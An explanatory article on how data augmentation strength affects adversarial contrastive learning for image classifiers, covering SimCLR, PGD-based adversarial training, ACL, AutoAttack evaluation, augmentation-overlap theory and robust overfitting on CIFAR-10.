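# Data augmentation strength in adversarial contrastive learning

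## What is adversarial contrastive learning, and how is augmentation strength measured?

Adversarial contrastive learning trains image-recognition networks, without labels, to withstand small image changes that an attacker has chosen to mislead them. It combines the older techniques of contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered versions of the same photograph, and adversarial training, which trains a network on images that carry the most damaging small distortion an attacker could find. Both techniques also use data augmentation, the random cropping, flipping or recolouring of training images. Contrastive learning needs a lot of augmentation, but adversarial training has usually worked best with little, and heavy augmentation makes the combined method less robust. To study this conflict, researchers need to measure augmentation strength and to test the robustness of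 a network trained without labels.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, birds and trucks, or CIFAR-100, which has the same format but a hundred classes. The small images shorten training, which matters because these methods often need a thousand epochs (passes through the training set), and the search for damaging distortions makes each pass slow.

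### Contrastive learning

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation. A good encoder gives similar representations to images with similar content, so that a very simple classifier can then label them. Many adversarial contrastive methods train their encoders in a way similar to SimCLR, the framework introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020).

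SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and augments each one twice at random. The result is $2N$ views, a view being a randomly augmented version of an image. The encoder $f$ turns each view into a representation $h$, and a small extra network, the projection head $g$, maps $h$ to a vector $z = g(h)$. For view $i$, the other view of the same photograph, $j$, is the positive. The remaining $2(N-1)$ views in the batch are the negatives. Training then lowers the InfoNCE loss:

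$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The sum runs over every view in the batch except $i$. The temperature $\tau$, a constant, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity; a low value concentrates training on the negatives most similar to view $i$.

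*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the name InfoNCE and describes the loss as the error in identifying the positive among a set of candidates. With 512 images in a batch, there are 1,023 candidates. An encoder that gave every pair the same similarity would have a loss of $\log 1023$, about 6.9, and the loss falls as the positive's similarity rises relative to the others. The formula doesn't use class labels, so images of two different cats are negatives for each other, just as images of a cat and a truck are.

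After pretraining, Chen and colleagues discarded the projection head and kept the encoder. A linear classifier did more than ten percentage points better on the encoder's output $h$ than on the head's output $z$. They attribute this to the loss, which trains $z$ to ignore whatever augmentation changes, so the head can remove information about colour or orientation that a later task might need. The wider pipeline has changed little since. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes pretraining on unlabelled images, then either fine-tuning the encoder or training a light classifier on top of it.

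### Adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a network misclassify it. Researchers limit its size with a budget, usually 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm on CIFAR-10. With this budget, the attacker may shift each pixel's red, green and blue values by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3% of the range.

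The standard search for such a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and computes how the network's loss would respond to a change in each pixel value. Each value then moves a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, and the attacker clips any value that has left the budget back to its edge. In symbols, one step is

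$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $y$ the correct label, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the clipping.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this search the inner half of a training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big)$$

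The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network so that this perturbation does little harm. In practice, training alternates between the two, perturbing a batch and then taking an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such a step lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner search is exact. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in reported experiments.

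Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used a budget of 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images (its standard accuracy) and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached a standard accuracy of 95.2%, so adversarial training lowered it by 7.9 percentage points.

### Combining the two

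Supervised adversarial training needs the label $y$ because the attacker looks for a perturbation that raises the loss on the correct class. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces this loss with the contrastive loss. Its method, ACL, processes each batch as follows.

1. Augment every image twice, as in SimCLR.
2. Run five steps of PGD on both views together, looking for perturbations that raise the contrastive loss. The attack drives the representations of the two views apart and towards those of other photographs.
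3. Compute the contrastive loss once on the clean views and once on the attacked views, and add the two with equal weight.
4. Update the encoder to lower the sum.

The order of the first two steps matters because the attacker perturbs images that augmentation has already cropped and recoloured. The encoder therefore learns to resist attacks on altered images, but it is tested against attacks on unaltered ones.

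The clean and attacked views form two streams through the same network. The streams share every convolutional weight but have separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale features by their mean and variance over the current batch. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) had argued that clean and adversarial images follow different distributions, so shared statistics would be accurate for neither. They therefore added a second set of normalisation layers for adversarial images alone. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary photographs, so they dropped this set after training. Jiang and colleagues wanted robustness, so by default they used the adversarial set at test time.

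To find out which parts of the design mattered, they pretrained encoders in several ways on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned each on labelled adversarial examples. The robust accuracies below were measured under PGD attacks.

| Pretraining | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| Clean views only (SimCLR) | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| Attacked views only | 78.68 | 50.12 |
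| One clean view matched to one attacked view | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| Both streams, separate normalisation (ACL) | 82.19 | 52.82 |
| Both streams, shared normalisation | 73.15 | 40.10 |

Pretraining on attacked views alone gave lower standard accuracy than no pretraining, but adding the clean stream raised it above the no-pretraining level. Surprisingly, when the same two losses were used with shared normalisation (last row), they produced a starting point worse than random weights on both measures.

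Another of their tests shows how much robustness depends on the normalisation layers. They froze an ACL encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output using clean images. With the clean stream's normalisation, the network scored 91.02% on unperturbed images and 0.20% under attack. With the adversarial stream's normalisation and the same convolutional weights, it scored 79.76% and 30.31%. In effect, ACL trains two encoders that share most of their parameters, and only the one using the adversarial stream's normalisation is robust.

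### The strength scale

ACL took its augmentations from SimCLR unchanged. They cut out a random piece of the image, enlarge it to full size, and flip it left to right half the time. They usually also jitter the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and sometimes remove the colour altogether. Supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally uses much weaker augmentations. It pads the image with a thin border and crops it back to 32 by 32 pixels at a random offset, which shifts the object by a few pixels. It also flips the image half the time, but leaves the colours unchanged.

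Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, measure augmentation strength with a single number, $s$, which runs from 0, where only the flip remains, to 1, the full contrastive recipe. Their published code scales every augmentation except the flip with $s$. The smallest permitted crop covers $1 - 0.9s$ of the image's area, colour jitter occurs with probability $0.8s$ and over a range that grows with $s$, and conversion to greyscale occurs with probability $0.2s$.

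| Setting | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest crop, as a share of the image's area | 100% | 55% | 10% |
| Probability of colour jitter | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Largest change in brightness, contrast and saturation | none | ±20% | ±40% |
| Largest shift in hue, as a share of the colour wheel | none | ±5% | ±10% |
| Probability of greyscale | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a horizontal flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

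On a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest crop at $s = 1$ is a patch of roughly 10 by 10 pixels, which the code stretches to 32 by 32. At $s = 0.5$, the smallest crop is about 24 by 24 pixels, large enough to keep most of the animal or vehicle in the frame.

A larger $s$ means stronger augmentation, but equal steps in $s$ do not add equal amounts of distortion. Cropping changes linearly with $s$, but the code scales both the probability and the range of colour jitter, so the average jitter at $s = 0.5$ is only a quarter of what it is at $s = 1$. A view keeps its original colours with probability $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ at full strength and $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ at half strength. The chance that both views in a pair keep them is under 3% at full strength and about 29% at half strength. Since $s$ changes all the augmentations together, an experiment that varies it cannot separate the effect of cropping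 from that of colour changes.

Augmentation at $s = 0$ is slightly milder than what supervised adversarial training normally uses, because it omits the small shift of pad-and-crop. No value of $s$ matches that supervised recipe exactly. At the other end, some contrastive learning uses stronger augmentation than $s = 1$. Chen and colleagues have their own strength parameter, which controls only colour, and their CIFAR-10 setting of 0.5 gives the same jitter as $s = 1$ here. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they doubled the jitter range and added blur.

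### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is measured by attacking the network, so a weak attack can make a fragile network look safe. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why PGD can fail. Its step size is fixed, so the search can stall at a poor solution. It also usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which becomes so small when a network is extremely confident that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even though a damaging perturbation may be close by.

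Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that never change from one network to the next:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and checks its own progress. It halves the step when too few recent steps have raised the loss, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same search with a different loss, which divides the lead of the correct class by a gap between the network's highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so overconfidence no longer hides the gradient.
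- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and needs only the network's output scores.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. An AutoAttack score is still an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed where these four fail, but it has become the standard measure. *ProFeAT* (2024), a more recent label-free method, uses it for its main comparison and a faster attack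 for secondary experiments. From here on, robust accuracies come from AutoAttack unless stated otherwise.

A pretrained encoder does not output classes, so researchers must add a classifier before they can measure accuracy under attack. They commonly do this in one of three ways. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on clean labelled images. Adversarial linear probing also freezes the encoder but trains the linear layer on adversarial examples. Adversarial full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and trains the whole network on labelled adversarial examples. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned this way for 25 epochs using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed copies of an image.

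In each case, the attack at test time should go through the encoder and the classifier together. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and parameters of both the encoder and the linear classifier.

Luo and colleagues tested the same pretraining methods under all three protocols on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy for supervised adversarial training, ACL, and RoCL, another adversarial contrastive method from 2020.

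| Pretraining | Linear probing (%) | Adversarial linear probing (%) | Adversarial full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |

ACL trails supervised training by almost nine points under linear probing but leads by half a point after full fine-tuning. RoCL's gap to supervised training changes even more, shrinking from 20 points to four. A reader who saw only the full fine-tuning results might conclude that labels hardly matter for robust pretraining.

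The columns differ so much because full fine-tuning itself adds a lot of robustness. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a network with no pretraining reached 49.36% under PGD after adversarial training with labels, and ACL pretraining raised this by about 3.5 points. Pretraining did save a lot of time, since the ACL encoder passed 47% after one epoch of fine-tuning, while a network starting from random weights took 74 epochs longer. But because most of the robustness in the final score comes from the labelled stage, the score is an insensitive measure for comparing pretraining recipes, including those that differ only in augmentation strength.

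Linear probing is better suited to that purpose because the linear layer is trained without attacks, so the combined network's robustness must come mostly from the encoder. Adversarial linear probing sits in between, because the layer can learn to rely on the features that hold up best under attack. For ACL, this raised robust accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.75 points. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) provides some independent support for trusting linear probing. It compared encoders pretrained on ImageNet and found that their vulnerability on ImageNet correlated strongly with their vulnerability under linear probing on other datasets. One contrastive model, MoCoV3, lost 54% of its accuracy to an attack on ImageNet and 56% to the same type of attack after linear probing.

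The probe's scores still depend on how people run it. Jiang and colleagues trained the linear layer on clean images and reported 30.31% accuracy for ACL under PGD. Luo and colleagues used the same method and nominally the same protocol, but measured 40.44% under 20-step PGD. The teams may have trained the linear layer differently, which could explain much of the gap. Ten points is more than many of the improvements that later papers report, so it is safest to compare scores that one team produced with one set-up.

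## Why does contrastive learning need strong augmentation?

A contrastive learner has no labels, so the augmentations largely determine what it must learn. The loss falls whenever the encoder matches two views of the same photograph, whatever feature it uses. Two mild crops of a beach scene both contain a lot of blue and yellow, in proportions that few other images in the batch share. An encoder can match them by their colour histograms (how often each colour value occurs) without learning anything about what the photograph shows.

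Chen and colleagues suspected that SimCLR was matching views by colour when random cropping was the only augmentation. They plotted colour histograms for several crops of two photographs, and the histograms alone were enough to tell which photograph a crop came from. Colour distortion removes this shortcut because it changes the colours of each view independently.

### SimCLR's augmentation tests

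In 2020, Chen and colleagues compared augmentations by pretraining encoders on ImageNet and measuring their accuracy with linear probing. They first cropped every image to a common size, then applied one or two augmentations to one view and left the other view unchanged. This one-sided design lowers all the scores, but it let them test the other augmentations without cropping as an augmentation. The right-hand column shows the accuracy when they applied cropping and then the named augmentation.

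| Augmentation | Alone (%) | After cropping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 33.1 | – |
| Colour distortion | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| Sobel filtering (keeps mainly edges) | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Random noise | 9.8 | 39.9 |
| Blur | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch) | 25.6 | 33.9 |
| Rotation | 2.6 | 30.2 |

No single augmentation gave good representations, even though the encoders could match the pairs almost perfectly. Adding colour distortion to cropping raised accuracy by 23 points. Sobel filtering, which also destroys the colour histogram, was the next best addition. Cutout, which leaves most of the colours unchanged, added less than a point. This ranking fits the colour explanation but doesn't prove it, since Sobel filtering removes other cues too.

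Chen and colleagues then varied the strength of colour distortion, this time augmenting both views. They also used the same augmentations to train a supervised network of the same design (ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network).

| Colour distortion strength | Contrastive (%) | Supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
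| 1, plus blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |

Increasing colour strength from 1/8 to 1, on a scale where 1/2 matches $s = 1$, raised contrastive accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered supervised accuracy by 1.3 points. The contrastive gain is much smaller than the 23 points in the first test, probably because even the weakest setting here removed all colour from a fifth of the views. AutoAugment, a set of augmentations tuned for supervised learning, gave the highest supervised accuracy (77.1%) but only 61.1% for contrastive learning.

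Part of the supervised networks' drop in accuracy came from short training. The networks in the table trained for 90 epochs. After 500 epochs, a supervised network trained with only crops reached 76.2%, and one trained with crops, colour distortion and blur reached 76.7%. Given enough training, strong augmentation therefore made little difference to supervised learning. A colour histogram rarely reveals an image's class, so augmentation has less of a shortcut to remove when a network trains on labels.

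### How overlapping views bring a class together

The colour shortcut explains why an encoder can learn little from weak augmentation, but not why strong augmentation puts two different cats close together even though the InfoNCE loss treats them as negatives and pushes them apart. An encoder could instead assign each photograph its own random point and map all of that photograph's views there. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* that if no two photographs share a view, such an encoder can reach the minimum of the loss while a classifier on top of it does barely better than guessing.

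They argue that augmentation overlap normally prevents this, because different images of one class can produce nearly identical views. The idea builds on *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which describes a graph of all possible views, with an edge between any two that could come from the same photograph. Photographs of two very different French bulldogs may have no view in common, but a chain of other bulldog photographs can connect them. The paper proves that minimising a variant of the contrastive loss amounts to spectral clustering on this graph, a classical way of dividing a graph into well-connected groups.

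*Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) introduced the augmentation-overlap theory, which Zhang and colleagues extended in their journal-length treatment. Their graph has photographs as its nodes, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Draw an edge between two photographs if some augmentation of the first gives the same view as some augmentation of the second. Close crops of two cars, for example, might both show just a tyre.
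2. Train the encoder until all views of any one photograph have nearly the same representation.
3. A view that two photographs share has only one representation. The other views of both photographs must lie close to it, so the two photographs end up close to each other.
4. The same holds along a chain of edges, so photographs with no view in common can still end up together.

If edges connect all the images of each class and no edges run between classes, each class becomes a cluster. The negatives still push different images apart, but they can't separate a view that two images share from itself.

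Suppose the dataset contains photographs of three cats (a tabby facing the camera, a tabby in profile and a black cat in profile) and three vehicles (a red lorry from the front, a red lorry from the side and a white van from the side). With weak augmentation, such as a flip and a small change in brightness, no two photographs share a view. The graph therefore has six isolated nodes, and the loss does not favour placing the black cat nearer to a tabby than to the van.

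With medium augmentation, crops of striped fur connect the two tabbies. Crops of an ear connect the tabby in profile to the black cat once the colour is removed and the brightness changed. The front-facing tabby and the black cat share no view, but the tabby in profile links them. Red panels connect the two lorries, and greyscale wheels connect the lorry seen from the side to the van. The graph has two groups, cats and vehicles, which a linear classifier can separate with very few labels.

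Excessive augmentation reduces the views to tiny patches. A dark patch might come from either the black cat's fur or the van's tyre, so it creates an edge between the two groups. Training then pulls all six photographs towards each other through that one edge, and the classes start to merge.

### The bound and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues turn this argument into a bound that rests on three main assumptions. Two views of one photograph must almost always have the same label, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ that they differ. The images of each class must form a connected graph. Training must also bring the representations of any two views of a photograph within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Then

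$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contr}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contr}}$ is the contrastive loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the loss of a simple classifier that compares each image with the average representation of every class. Both are rescaled to allow for the number of negatives and classes. $D$ is the length of the longest path needed to link two images of the same class, $M$ is the number of negatives, and $e$ is about 2.718.

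The classification loss exceeds the contrastive loss by at most an amount that depends on how far apart a class's images are in the graph, how well training aligns the views, how often augmentation changes the label, and how many negatives there are. A similar lower bound holds, so the two losses converge if alignment is perfect, labels never change, and the number of negatives grows without limit.

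Stronger augmentation tightens the bound by adding edges within each class, which reduces $D$, but loosens it by changing more labels, which raises $\alpha$. The best strength connects each class while leaving different classes separate.

The bound helps show which quantities affect the classification loss and in which direction, but it is too loose to predict accuracy. With ten classes, the rescaled classification loss differs by only about 0.93 between guessing and perfect separation. If 5% of pairs had different labels, the term $4\sqrt{\alpha}$ alone would be 0.89.

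Zhang and colleagues also study a simplified model in which the images of each class are scattered around a centre on a sphere, and augmentation adds random noise of strength $r$. The strength needed to connect a class falls as the number of images grows, because neighbouring images are closer together, and rises with the number of dimensions. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, and noise strong enough to connect them would make their subjects unrecognisable. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that contrastive learning needs augmentations such as cropping and colour jitter, which change the pixels a lot but usually leave the subject recognisable.

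### Does accuracy rise and then fall?

Zhang and colleagues first tested the prediction on artificial data. They drew points from two patches at opposite poles of a sphere, one for each class, and trained a small network on 5,000 of them with InfoNCE. Without augmentation, every point was isolated. Accuracy rose with $r$ and peaked at $r = 0.5$, where any two points of the same class were at most two steps apart and no edge connected the classes. With stronger augmentation, the two classes became connected and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level.

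They then trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with random cropping, varying only the permitted crop size. Crops that covered at least 99% of the image gave 25% accuracy, and most images in the graph were isolated. Crops covering 8% to 100% gave 75% accuracy, and 96.4% of the edges connected images of the same class. Crops covering 1% to 3%, roughly three to five pixels across, gave 29% accuracy, and 87.6% of the edges connected images of different classes. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of random edges would connect different classes, so the tiny patches carried very little information about class.

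The accuracies support the theory more directly than the edge counts do. It is impossible to check every augmentation of two images for a common view, so the authors augmented each image 20 times and drew an edge between two images if a pretrained network gave a view of one and a view of the other similar enough representations. That network may already place images of the same class near each other, which could inflate the 96.4% figure.

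On the strength scale from 0 to 1, the crop setting with the highest clean accuracy of the three is close to $s = 1$, where the smallest crop covers 10% of the image. The excessive setting is far outside the scale, because even at $s = 1$ many crops show most of the photograph. Together with SimCLR's colour results, this suggests that contrastive learning without attacks benefits from stronger augmentation over most or all of the scale.

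Some researchers disagree about how harmless strong augmentation is. Zhang and colleagues consider it natural to assume that augmentation rarely changes an image's label. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?*, argue that this assumption often fails, and show crops of a single dog photograph that look like a ship, fog and a blanket. They recommend weak augmentation with extra images from a generative model, which can supply the missing connections between images of a class. This fits the simplified model above, in which a larger dataset needs less augmentation. They also compress the original images to reduce labelling errors, but found that this can also remove useful connections.

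### Is the overlap real?

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, question whether views overlap enough for any of this to explain contrastive learning. For each CIFAR-10 class, they trained a network to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images a view came from. Even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations, the networks averaged more than 99.5% accuracy on new views of those images. No classifier could be this accurate if different images often produced the same view.

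Their alternative explanation is inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and training method to find some solutions rather than others. When views don't overlap, many encoders, including useless ones, minimise the contrastive loss, and the architecture helps determine which one training finds. They illustrate this with artificial data whose first few coordinates determine the label, and an augmentation that shrinks the other coordinates.

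| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal solution, built by hand | 4.939 | 100 |
| Useless solution, built by hand | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear encoder had the highest loss and nearly perfect accuracy, because it was too simple to represent the useless solutions. Saunshi and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image so that no two images shared a view. A ResNet-18 still learned good representations. A Vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, reached a much lower loss but classified images little better than chance.

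Zhang and colleagues' own results are consistent with a role for inductive bias. In their comparison of augmentations on CIFAR-10, the contrastive loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Nearly uncropped images also gave 25% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though most of them had no edges.

Later theoretical work develops the same point. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that an encoder with limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) proves that when views vary in only some respects, an encoder that distorts the data's underlying geometry can have a lower loss than one that preserves it. Its CIFAR-10 experiments fit the prediction that architecture matters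 more when views vary less.

The two explanations are compatible if overlap can be approximate. A classifier trained to tell 5,000 photographs apart can use tiny differences between two tyres, while a convolutional encoder may still give both tyres similar representations. The architecture therefore affects which views count as nearly the same, and strong augmentation makes the result depend less on the architecture. Saunshi and colleagues found that their three architectures performed similarly with the full SimCLR augmentations, but that the differences grew when they removed cropping and flipping.

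Neither explanation covers adversarial attacks. The overlap bound applies to the views that augmentation produces, but does not account for the worst-case small perturbation of those views. An encoder can therefore separate the classes well on clean images and still fail under attack, as the ACL encoder did with its clean normalisation layers. An attacker can also change an image in ways that no crop or colour change would, so two classes that share no views may still be close enough for a perturbation to make their images coincide.

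## Does strong augmentation harm adversarial training when labels are available?

If strong augmentation makes an adversarial contrastive learner less robust, the cause could be the contrastive loss or adversarial training itself. Supervised adversarial training helps separate the two. Labels already specify which images belong together, so augmentation only has to add variety to the training set. If robustness still falls as augmentation gets stronger, the contrastive loss can't be the whole cause.

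### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network's performance on test images usually keeps improving as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then drops, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD reached 56.8% soon after they first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, but dropped to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

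Early stopping avoids most of this loss by using the network saved at the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out training images. Augmentation is another common remedy for overfitting, so Rice and colleagues went beyond the usual flip and pad-and-crop and tried cutout and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. They also tried adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-18, with each remedy at its best setting.

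| Remedy | Best epoch (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Weak cutout or mixup did not prevent the overfitting, and strong versions kept the network from fitting the data well. Neither augmentation clearly beat early stopping, but neither lowered the peak, so this is evidence that they failed to help, not that they did harm. The extra images raised the peak by more than six points, so the network could use more data, but altered copies of the same images were a poor substitute.

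Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced robust overfitting to training images on which the network already has a low loss under attack. After training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, they continued training either without perturbing those images or without the images at all. Robust accuracy still fell badly in the first case, but much less in the second. They suggest that the network increasingly relies on features that withstand attack on the training images but not on test images. If so, augmentation could help by keeping the training images from becoming too easy.

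### Why altered images can lower robustness

Luo and colleagues also applied their augmentation strength scale to supervised adversarial training and found that aggressive augmentation lowered performance. This experiment is the closest supervised match to the problem in adversarial contrastive learning because it uses the same crops and colour changes. The labels define the loss, so the contrastive objective can't have caused the drop. The experiment doesn't show whether cropping or colour changes caused it, or whether a different training procedure would prevent it.

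Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation. They treat augmented training images and plain test images as two different domains, and apply a standard bound from learning theory:

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{test}} \le \epsilon_{\mathrm{aug}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_{\mathrm{test}}$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}$ are the network's expected errors on plain and augmented images, $d$ measures the gap between the two image distributions, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single network of the chosen type can achieve on both. Augmentation lowers the first term on the right by reducing overfitting, but it also widens the gap between the distributions. A small network may not fit both kinds of image well, which makes $\lambda$ larger.

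The same bound applies to ordinary training, where strong augmentation often helps. Addepalli and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial training is different. First, it is a harder task that takes more capacity, because the network must classify correctly everywhere within the budget around each image. Second, an augmented image may be similar to the original in the features a network computes but very different in pixel values. Attacks change pixel values, so the perturbations the network learns to resist on augmented images may differ from the perturbations used in attacks on unaugmented ones.

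They tested this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment, a set of augmentations tuned for ordinary supervised learning. They measured robustness with the GAMA attack, whose scores for their networks are within 0.3 points of AutoAttack's. WRN stands for Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels in each layer, and the two numbers after the name give the network's depth and width.

| Network | Training augmentation | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
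|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Flip and pad-and-crop | 82.41 | 50.00 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAugment added | 82.54 | 48.11 |
| WRN-34-10 | Flip and pad-and-crop | 86.71 | 55.58 |
| WRN-34-10 | AutoAugment added | 86.80 | 53.99 |

AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points but left standard accuracy almost unchanged, as expected from the argument about pixel values. The augmented images were also harder to classify under attack. When Addepalli and colleagues attacked AutoAugmented test images, the ResNet-18 trained on such images scored only 43.22%.

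Too little augmentation is even worse. Without even the flip and pad-and-crop, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy was 43.20%, almost seven points lower than with the mild recipe. Supervised adversarial training therefore needs some augmentation too, and the dispute is about how much more is useful.

### Averaging the network's weights

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that strong augmentation became useful once they averaged the network's weights over time. Alongside the weights $\theta$ that training updates, they kept a running average

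$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$$

and used $\theta'$ at test time. With $\tau = 0.999$, the average covers roughly the last thousand training steps. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and attacked it with a mixture of AutoAttack's gradient searches and one further attack, which gives nearly the same scores as AutoAttack. All the networks in the table use averaged weights, and all but the first use pad-and-crop or a stronger augmentation.

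| Augmentation | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.74 |
| Pad-and-crop | 54.44 |
| RandAugment | 55.46 |
| Mixup | 55.62 |
| AutoAugment | 55.68 |
| CutMix | 57.50 |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations at an adjustable strength. CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with a piece of another and mixes their labels in proportion. CutMix gave the best result by a wide margin, but without weight averaging its peak was about the same as pad-and-crop's.

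Rebuffi and colleagues argue that averaging the weights works like combining the predictions of several networks, which helps most if the networks are equally accurate but make different mistakes. They compared three snapshots from one training run, all with robust accuracy of about 53%. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. Robust overfitting reduces this benefit because it makes later snapshots worse, and the average includes them. CutMix prevented the overfitting, so averaging over more steps always improved the result. With pad-and-crop, averaging over too many steps lowered it.

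### The kind of augmentation

Mixup blends two whole images, while CutMix pastes an unblended patch of one onto the other. Mixup worked best when it changed the images only slightly. Cutout and CutMix worked best with windows 20 pixels wide, which can cover nearly two fifths of a CIFAR-10 image. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore suggest that augmentation for robustness should preserve low-level features such as edges and textures, even if it changes much of the picture.

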